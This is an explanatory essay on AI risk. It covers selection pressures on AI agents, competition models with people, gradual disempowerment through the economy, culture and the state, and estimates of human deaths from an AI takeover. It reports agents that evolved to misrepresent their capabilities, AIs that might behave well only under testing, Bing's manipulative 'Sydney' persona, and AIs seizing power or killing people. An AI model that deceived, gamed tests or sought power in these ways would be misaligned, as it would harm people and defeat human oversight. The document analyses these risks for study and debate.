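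Animals do help one another, and biologists have explanations for it, but Hendrycks thinks the main ones would leave people out. Kin selection follows a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, under which a tendency to help relatives can spread when

r × b > c

where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an r of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between an AI and a person r is roughly zero, and no benefit is large enough. People are much closer kin to cows, as Hendrycks points out, and he would not want AIs to treat people as people treat cows. AIs that favoured their kin would favour other AIs.

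Reciprocity, or helping those who are likely to return the favour, works only while the other side has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks AIs might cooperate with people if their abilities are similar, but like Yudkowsky and Soares, he expects far more capable AIs to have little use for people as partners. He compares this to how people cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens.

### Losing share without shrinking

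If AIs spread faster than people, it does not follow that people decline. Suppose AI systems run 1 per cent of an economy and people run the other 99 per cent. AI-run activity grows at 20 per cent a year and human-run activity at 3 per cent, both continuously compounded. After t years, AI's share is:

share = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−0.17t))

The 0.17 is the difference between the two growth rates.

| Years | AI's share of activity | Human-run activity, compared with the start |
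|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 5% | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 23% | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 62% | 2.5 times |
| 40 | 90% | 3.3 times |
| 54 | 99% | 5.1 times |

After 30 years, people no longer run most of the economy, but they run about two and a half times as much activity as at the start. After 54 years, they run only 1 per cent of the economy, but that share is five times the size of the whole human-run economy at the start. This is relative disempowerment, in which people might have very little say in what happens next but would not necessarily be poor.

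Hendrycks does not always distinguish displacement from extinction. He warns in one place that people would become a "displaced, second-class species" and in another that AI agents could bring humanity's fitness to zero, which would mean extinction. Both outcomes are compatible with the conditions for selection, because those conditions cover which AIs spread but not how their spread affects people.

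### When people and machines need the same thing

The table assumes that neither side's growth gets in the way of the other's. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard model of what happens when it does. Let H be the number of people and A the number of AI-run machines:

dH/dt = rH(1 − (H + aA)/K)

dA/dt = sA(1 − (A + bH)/M)

K is the number of people the available resources could support if there were no machines, and M is the number of machines they could support if there were no people. When resources are plentiful, the human population grows at rate r and the machine population at rate s. The number a is how much one machine reduces the room for people, relative to one more person, and b is how much one person reduces the room for machines, relative to one more machine.

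The outcome depends on whether each side could recover from very low numbers while the other was at its maximum. People could if aM is less than K, and machines could if bK is less than M.

| Can people recover? | Can machines recover? | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| No | Yes | Machines exclude people |
| Yes | No | People exclude machines |
| No | No | One side excludes the other, depending on where they start |

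Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people without machines or 100 billion machines without people, a is 0.05, and b is 0.5. About 5.1 billion people and 97 billion machines then coexist. If better technology raises the limit for machines to 300 billion and nothing else changes, the human population falls towards zero. Each machine still takes only a twentieth of the room a person does, but 300 billion machines take the room of 15 billion people (aM), which is more than the 10 billion the Earth can support (K).

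Who survives depends on how much the two sides' needs overlap and how many machines there can be. Neither growth rate appears in the conditions. Fast growth brings the outcome sooner, but it affects who survives only in the last row of the table.

While there is spare land, people can plant more wheat and machines can put up more solar panels. Once all the land is in use, every new solar farm replaces a field or something else. If people's share of the land then falls, they have less land, and a population that needs a certain amount of land per person must eventually shrink.

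The model leaves out property, trade and law, and it treats K as fixed, although AI might raise K by improving crops. It therefore cannot predict what will happen to people. But it does imply that anyone who expects extinction by competition has to show that machines will use so much of what people need that people die out, and that nothing will stop the machines.

### Neanderthals, gorillas and invasive species

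The Neanderthals seem to be an example of this kind of exclusion. They lived in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, around the time modern humans spread through Europe. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological evidence with climate simulations, found that the two groups exploited similar niches, and attributed the extinction to competition. In 2019 *Living on the edge* still called competition for food the most commonly accepted explanation, though it noted that some prehistorians doubt the newcomers were superior. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* lists some of the evidence that complicates the competition explanation, including the Neanderthals' flexible diet and complex technology.

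Neanderthals might have died out even without competition from modern humans. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled Neanderthal populations that were already small before modern humans arrived. Small populations suffer from inbreeding, runs of bad luck in births and deaths, and Allee effects, in which individuals do worse because there are few others, for example when they cannot find mates. The models suggest that these problems might have been enough to cause extinction, even if Neanderthals had the same abilities as modern humans. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (2021) describes demography as the main factor.

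Climate change may have added to the pressure, but it seems weak as a complete explanation, since the Neanderthals had already lived through several ice ages and warm periods. They also interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes mathematically how the larger population could have absorbed the Neanderthals through repeated small immigrations. These explanations can all be partly true, and nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

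The comparison with people and AI is therefore weaker than it first appears. Bad luck alone could wipe out a few scattered bands but not eight billion people, although it could matter if something else first reduced humanity to small groups. People also cannot interbreed with AI. The nearest equivalent is a suggestion by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, like the two microbes whose merger led to complex cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes this idea as speculative.

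Hendrycks also compares people to gorillas, which are at risk of extinction although most humans have no wish to harm them. Poachers do kill some gorillas deliberately, however, and Ebola has killed many more. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than a thousand because people protect them and their forests. Their survival depends on human goodwill, so the comparison offers some reassurance if AIs turn out to have goodwill toward people.

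His other comparison is with invasive species. Newcomers have wiped out many native animals, especially on islands, but often by eating them or bringing disease. Brown tree snakes ate most of Guam's native forest birds. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels over most of Britain, partly by competing for food and partly by carrying a virus that kills the reds. Extinction through competition alone is much harder to document. New Zealand has roughly as many introduced plant species growing wild as native ones, yet few of the native plants have died out. This fits the model, in which a successful newcomer can take most of the space and still leave its competitors alive.

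### Breeders or nature?

The Price equation applies to selection by a dog breeder as well as by a drought, because it doesn't specify what determines the number of copies. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their objection on this in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but object that Hendrycks's examples of selfishness come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Many dog breeds became meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish, because people ruthlessly killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them breed. They argue that AI developers are in the breeder's position, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

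They also deny that market competition must make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources, would be a grave danger. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures" and considers the instrumental convergence argument more contestable.

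Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding, and replied that breeders under competitive pressure are not free to choose. If a company must pick the most profitable agent or go out of business, it makes little difference whether the selection counts as artificial or natural. Tests for bad behaviour may also favour agents that behave well only during tests, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only when they were being tested. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, because aggressive people learned to hold back when they might be caught. And once a business depends on an agent, the business can't easily stop using it.

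Boudry and Friederich object that an agent has no reason to hide its selfishness unless it is already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They are right, but selection can act on even a trace of selfishness, which training could produce by giving an AI unintended aims.

The airline comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The market punishes an airline for a crash because the crash kills the airline's own customers and makes headlines. An AI agent that deceives a regulator or a competitor may serve its owner very well, and the victims may never find out. When the harm falls on others, the people who choose which AIs to develop and use may well prefer the harmful ones.

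Müller, Steels and Szathmáry revived the dispute in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could evolve faster than living things because it can inherit acquired improvements and does not have to wait for lucky mutations. The three scientists want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. Boudry responded in the same journal that evolvable AI was "domesticated, not feral", and the three replied that the threat was too serious to leave to intuition.

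### Experiments with competing agents

Researchers have begun to test some of this directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that all ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose instructions were an altered copy of a top-five earner's.

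In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but each token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent produced cost one unit. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens would have lost 209 units a round and gone bankrupt in the fifth. The surviving instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy had dropped to 10 per cent.

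The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid, so none of them could have planned this. Rewriting the instructions did not explain it either, because when the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy drifted upwards, though not significantly in statistical terms. Selection for low cost had removed the working-out that correct answers depended on.

Both sides can cite this experiment. The first market did what a breeder would want, and any customer who checked the answers would have dismissed the agents in the second. But many buyers cannot check what they buy, and most real systems face pressure to save tokens. The experiment shows that selection can produce a bad trait nobody asked for. It doesn't show agents seeking power or resisting shutdown, and the paper describes its rules as simple rather than realistic.

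In a separate experiment, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had agents compete for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after each attempt. Across 50 scenarios, the agents converged on misrepresenting what they could do and increasingly justified doing so. This is closer to what Hendrycks fears, although the agents learned from experience and the researchers did not replace losing agents with copies of winning ones.

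Other results point towards cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models writing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. The strategies then competed in a simulated population, where successful ones replaced others. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, the results were biased towards cooperation. However, the outcome seems to depend on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which cooperation increased over the generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o.

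Hendrycks expects AIs to cooperate with one another and leave people out, so cooperation between AIs would not in itself refute him. An experiment to test his prediction would have to include people, or stand-ins for them, and reduce over time what they could offer the AIs in return.

### How the selection could end

Natural selection needs a population that varies, so it would stop, or nearly stop, if a single actor controlled which AIs existed. Hendrycks describes a hopeful scenario in which a well-meaning laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that hardly anyone develops a rival version. He considers this highly improbable, because different users want different agents and several developers are already making progress. He also proposes a "Leviathan" of cooperating AIs that would restrain any AI trying to seize power. The Leviathan would fail if one AI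 became stronger than all the others combined, and it could be catastrophic if the AIs colluded against people.

Governments could enforce an agreement that allows many AIs but stops anyone from gaining an advantage by loosening the rules the AIs must follow. Hendrycks recommends this, although he thinks it would require unprecedented cooperation. Arms control treaties show that rivals can agree to limit a danger. But inspectors can count missiles, and they may find it much harder to tell whether an AI that passes every test would obey the rules afterwards.

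A singleton would end the competition without necessarily improving anything for people. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would be a singleton, indifferent to people and without rivals. But a singleton that cared about people could leave them land and energy without being overtaken, whereas an AI in a close race might fall behind if it did. A singleton would also have to keep its own copies from developing different goals. Hendrycks points out that departments within a company often put their own survival ahead of the company's goals, and an AI that delegated work to other AIs could have the same problem.

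Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would be subject to blind selection, even without a singleton, since they could design their successors deliberately. Hendrycks expects competition to limit that freedom, because AIs that valued anything besides their own spread would lose ground to those that didn't. If Boudry and Friederich are right, selection might last only until AIs took control of designing their successors. But those AIs would be the ones that had spread during the competition, and they might pass on the traits that had helped them spread.

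## Institutions that stop needing people

Hendrycks's argument depends on harmful AIs spreading at the expense of harmless ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future even if every AI did what its owner asked. They look at three large systems that people live in: the economy, culture and the state. They call a system *aligned* to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they make six claims:

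1. The economy, culture and the state now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems aligned on purpose, for example by voting, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
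5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can cause drift in the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

### Explicit and implicit control

*Explicit control* is deliberate action to steer a system, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. *Implicit control* is the influence people have because the system cannot run without them. A government that wants its soldiers to fight has to feed them and keep most of them loyal, whether or not it holds elections. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control does more than voting to keep states responsive to their people. They think people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

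Being needed is weak protection on its own. Caribbean plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and still worked many of them to death, because they could buy more. Dependence seems to protect people when they can withhold their work and when replacements are expensive. AI could make replacements very cheap, which supports the worry. But the same history suggests that some of the protection attributed to dependence has come from laws and political rights.

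### The economy

In the United States, workers earn about 60 per cent of GDP when it is counted as income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent when it is counted as spending. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want wages, and she can pay for it because she does something useful herself.

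Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sums to do. If AI can do the remaining work too, displaced workers may find no new jobs, as Russell also fears, and the money that used to pay them goes to whoever owns the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push companies in this direction. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals. Training a human expert takes years, whereas copying a trained AI takes only computing power. Employers of people must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which have an equivalent for AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up. Students who think AI will soon do the accounts have less reason to become accountants, and having fewer accountants gives firms another reason to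 buy the AI.

Workers might get no warning from their wages. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete.

As people's share of income falls, companies have less reason to make what people want. A growing share of the economy might consist of AI systems buying computing power, energy and materials for purposes that no person chose. People could still be well off, or they could be priced out of land and energy.

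People who lose their wages lose their influence as consumers only if no other income replaces their pay. Shops compete just as hard for the money of a pensioner who lives on dividends or a state pension. Whether other income does replace wages depends on property law, taxes and benefits, so much of the economic argument rests on what happens to the state.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They borrow the idea that cultural items compete and spread somewhat as living things do. A good recipe spreads because it benefits the people who use it. Harmful ideas spread too, but they have always needed living people to carry them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

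AI can write stories, pass them on and read them, so an idea might spread because it suits machines. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

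AI could also speed up the competition between ideas. An AI can test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and keep the most persuasive, where a person can try only a few. Societies have slowly learned to be wary of spam and online propaganda, but they might not learn fast enough to keep up with AI. Many people would also welcome AI friends, teachers and romantic partners, which would offer them more patience and affection than they can easily get from other people.

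Human culture could do well in some respects and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are marginal in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before.

The cultural argument is the most speculative of the three. As long as people choose what to watch and read, whatever AI produces has to appeal to them. This protects people only partly, since they also choose things that are bad for them. But the chatbot persona Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to keep it from reappearing, so people were still deciding which personas survived.

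### The state

Governments depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues also mention South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies after their authoritarian governments invested in education.

A made-up example shows how AI could weaken this dependence without making anyone poorer. Suppose workers earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of income and pay 25 per cent of that in tax. Owners of capital earn the other 40 and pay 15 per cent. AI then makes the economy six times as large, but total wages stay the same.

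| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 600 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Tax from wages | 15 | 15 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 540 |
| Tax from capital | 6 | 81 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 71% | 16% |

Workers earn the same wages and pay the same taxes as before. But their share of government revenue has fallen from 71 per cent to 16 per cent, so the government has much less reason to care whether they are healthy, educated or content.

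Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell. A government with autonomous weapons that reliably obeyed it would not face that risk from them, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began. AI could also draft laws, interpret them and advise judges, until the law became too complicated for people to follow without AI's help.

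Governments would have good reasons to allow all this. AI officials would be fast and cheap, and if their makers had succeeded in controlling them, they would not take bribes or build factions. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections could continue, although the winners might do little more than approve what AI systems had prepared.

### What oil states show

States that live on oil income, which political scientists call *rentier states*, already depend less on their people than most states do. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a real example of what AI income might do. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

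Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison in *Position*, which proposes taxing AI use by the token. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. Both governments have spent oil money on schools, hospitals, subsidies and public jobs, while giving citizens little say in government. Both countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

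Other countries have stayed democratic despite their resource wealth. Norway was an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969. It saves much of the income in a public fund, still taxes wages, and lets voters change the government. Botswana found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. These cases suggest that it matters a great deal what institutions a country already has when the money arrives. Many rich democracies would be more like Norway than Saudi Arabia when AI income arrived.

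The small Gulf states do not fit the idea of implicit control well. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work, but they cannot vote and get few of the benefits that citizens receive. Citizenship has protected people there better than usefulness has. But employers can easily replace one migrant worker with another, and the rulers still want loyal citizens in the army and police.

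Oil also replaces much less than AI might. It gives a government money, but people still have to collect the rubbish, command the troops and run the ministries. Norway's democracy has never been tested in a state that could do without officials and soldiers as well as taxes. The oil comparison therefore shows that a state can stop listening to people it doesn't need, but not that it usually does or how far this could go.

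### How trouble spreads without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems' influence on one another can do harm as easily as good. Voters could demand regulation if companies stopped serving people, and the press could expose a government that became oppressive. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

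Solving a problem in one system can also increase the strain on another. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the state taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but the state has more power over them because they depend on it for income, and they have less influence over the state because it needs them much less. Letting the state regulate AI-made culture would similarly give officials more control over what people see and say. If citizens got more direct control over the state instead, harmful cultural trends would have more effect on the state.

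This does not explain why the connections should do more harm than good, given that the systems start out fairly well aligned. The paper argues that all three would come under pressure to replace people at the same time, because AI would be cheaper or better in each. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws.

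All of this can happen without any AI seeking power. A company automates its warehouse to save money, a ministry buys an AI system because a rival country has one, and a lonely man prefers talking to a chatbot. AI becomes indispensable here just by being useful, whereas Agent-5 in *AI 2027* made itself useful as part of a plan.

For the same reason, making each AI obey its user would not be enough. A warehouse AI that cuts costs and an advertising AI that sells more of the product can both follow their instructions perfectly while people in general lose influence, just as cars can all obey their drivers and still end up in a traffic jam.

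### Why obedient AIs might not prevent it

Critics doubt this. If people had honest and very capable AI advisers, they argue, someone would surely ask whether humanity was losing control, and the AI would explain the problem and suggest solutions. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* reports a related objection that *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it and change its aims, would deal with the problem, but Kulveit and his co-authors disagree.

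Kulveit expects many of the important AIs to serve organisations, whose interests can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. He compares this to the British monarchy. Medieval kings had a large say in taxes and could spend the money, but today's king has practically no say in the taxes that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects in his name. A president could likewise keep the title and sign whatever the government's AI systems had prepared. If the systems obeyed the president personally instead, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

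The monarchy is a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, though. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. Later kings knew what could happen if they resisted. A president with good AI advice might also see the danger early and have the systems changed. For this reason, some critics expect AI to concentrate power in a few people, such as rulers or the owners of AI companies, rather than take it from everyone.

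A warning also does little for someone who cannot act on it alone. Suppose a shipping company's AI warns the owner that automation is making people politically irrelevant. If she stops automating but her competitors don't, she goes bankrupt and people still become irrelevant. The companies would all have to stop together and agree on who bears the cost. AI could help them negotiate, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But better negotiators don't guarantee an agreement, particularly between governments that fear each other.

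People's wishes can also conflict with each other. Someone may want a say in how her country is run but also want to spend the evening watching television. An AI that helps her watch television is still obeying her. Pushing her to attend a political meeting for her own good might serve her better, but the AI would then be steering her. Developers would have to decide which wish to put first, and a company that earns money from her attention has a reason to favor the one that keeps her watching.

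*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to let a well-aligned AI take over could be a grave mistake. The disagreement is largely about whether people could still take those decisions back after a few decades.

The same essay suggests that people could respond to gradual problems as they appear, whereas the signs of a coup or an AI takeover may come too late. This argument is strongest for the early years, because a slow process gives people time but also wears away the skills, money and political influence they would need to use it.

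### Kasirzadeh's two kinds of existential risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already argued that a catastrophe could build up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides *existential risks*, which are risks of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, into *decisive* and *accumulative* ones. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event. In an accumulative catastrophe, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until something triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

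She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have left people unsure what to believe. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, nobody trusts official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

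Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it need not involve a collapse:

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A single superintelligence | Many AI systems that each cause local harm | Many AI systems that do useful work |
| How it spreads | Quickly, through almost every system | Through particular sectors, whose problems make one another worse | Through competition and the links between economy, culture and state |
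| Institutions beforehand | Possibly sound | Increasingly fragile | Possibly more efficient than ever |
| Ending | Extinction or permanent loss of potential | A trigger causes irreversible collapse | People lose their influence, perhaps without any crash |

The differences affect what governments should watch for. To guard against decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many regulators to monitor different sectors and share what they find. Regulators looking for breakdowns could miss gradual disempowerment, because everything might appear to be working well.

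Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence of rapid spread, but societies recovered from it. Her scenario gives a better explanation of how a collapse could become global than of why it would be permanent.

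### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit treat people too much like onlookers. He points out that the feedback loops in their accounts only make things worse. He thinks such accounts leave out the unrest that AI would probably provoke, and that this unrest could slow AI down, redirect it or stop it.

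Workers have often organised to resist new machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023, partly to demand protection from AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to it.

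People might react to superintelligence before it exists. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which responses to its expected arrival become strong enough to change how AI develops. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent that disempowerment.

He also doubts that events would follow the same course everywhere. The European Union has strong worker protections that might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this variation because, if some countries hold AI back to protect their people's influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence.

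The charge of passivity is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues recommend limits on AI's authority, taxes on AI income and stronger democratic institutions, so they think people can act. But they regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it. They also discuss revolt, and expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make it much less effective.

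Whether resistance succeeds may depend largely on when it happens. The Hollywood writers won restrictions on AI because studios still needed them to write scripts. The Luddites faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. If people rebelled only after AI had replaced the workers who might strike and the soldiers who might refuse to shoot, they would have the least power to win.

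## Takeover that leaves people alive

People could lose every means of resisting AI and still be alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. In that case, he expects about 50 per cent of people to die on average and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

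Greenblatt's 50 per cent is an average over very different futures, including some where everyone dies and others where almost nobody does. It isn't a prediction that half of humanity will die. Both figures are also conditional on a takeover, so neither is the overall chance that AI will kill someone or everyone.

These are Greenblatt's guesses, with no data behind them. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He started writing them to explain why he expected more deaths than someone else did, but he also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, since he finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

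### Christiano's reply to Soares

The dispute goes back to 2023, when Soares published *But why would the AI kill us?*, about what an AI would do if it were completely indifferent to people. He was responding to the popular view that such an AI would ignore the Earth and mine asteroids, since most of the solar system's energy and material lies elsewhere. Soares replied that the AI could take the energy in plants and animals as well as the Sun's, and that if it took all the sunlight, people would freeze even if it never touched them.

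Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, answered in the comments. He thought a takeover had roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, where Soares's argument seemed to imply 99 per cent. He agreed that very fast industrial growth could wreck the human habitat, but guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would slow an AI down by about a month, and that killing people would gain it only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources. Even a very faint preference about people, for or against, would outweigh such small gains. Christiano therefore thought the argument should be about whether an AI would have such a preference.

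Humanity produces about $100 trillion worth of goods and services a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than this on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they don't believe in. He could not think of a plausible account of how AIs work that would justify being confident they would care about people even less than that.

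Christiano still expected many deaths, though mostly for other reasons. AIs at war with one another might take whatever people had, because a few days' advantage could decide the war. A fairly weak AI might kill people, or threaten to, because it could not win otherwise. An AI might also want something specific that left no room for people, such as turning the Earth into one giant data centre. He thought each of these was more likely than an AI killing people out of complete indifference.

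Soares conceded in his post that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation and let the originals die. He did not rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in a zoo kept by aliens, but he thought this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agreed with Christiano, replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die would mislead them if it isn't true. That seems right, because people would take the warning literally, and a permanent loss of control wouldn't by itself make it true.

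### What it would cost to spare people

If the AIs' industry were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, they would have to slow down to spare people, at least until they had built shelters or moved the most damaging industry into space. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use.

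Delay costs something because the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually get to galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the reachable volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion:

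share lost per year ≈ 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

By waiting a month, an AI would lose about one part in 66 billion of the universe it could otherwise get, and by waiting five years it would lose slightly less than a billionth. Greenblatt's figure therefore holds for an AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get and doesn't mind when it gets it. For an AI that was impatient or racing a rival, a month's delay might be a large loss.

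Energy is another measure of what it would take to preserve humans. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, estimates that a human body needs about 100 watts. Eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or 0.8 terawatts. The table compares this with two more generous allowances.

| What people would get | Power | Share of the Sun's total output | Share of the sunlight the Earth absorbs |
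|---|---|---|---|
| The energy their bodies use | 0.8 terawatts | 2 parts in 10^15 | 7 parts in a million |
| Enough sunlight to grow their food, if crops store 1% of it | 80 terawatts | 2 parts in 10^13 | 0.07% |
| All the sunlight that now reaches the Earth | 174,000 terawatts | 1 part in 2.2 billion | All of it |

The third column applies to an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, called a *Dyson swarm*. The last column applies to an AI still confined to the Earth, for which the same 0.8 terawatts is a share about three billion times as large, though still only seven parts in a million. But people need more than the energy in their food, and farming now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. Sparing people therefore takes the largest share of an AI's resources at the beginning, when AIs compete with people for land and have nowhere else to build.

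Even an AI with vast resources would have to make some effort to keep the Earth habitable if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth would orbit faster, taking about four months at half the Earth's distance, so a gap in the swarm would not stay lined up with the Earth by itself. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which could overheat the planet unless the AI directed it elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could probably solve both problems if it wanted to.

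### Where slight caring might come from

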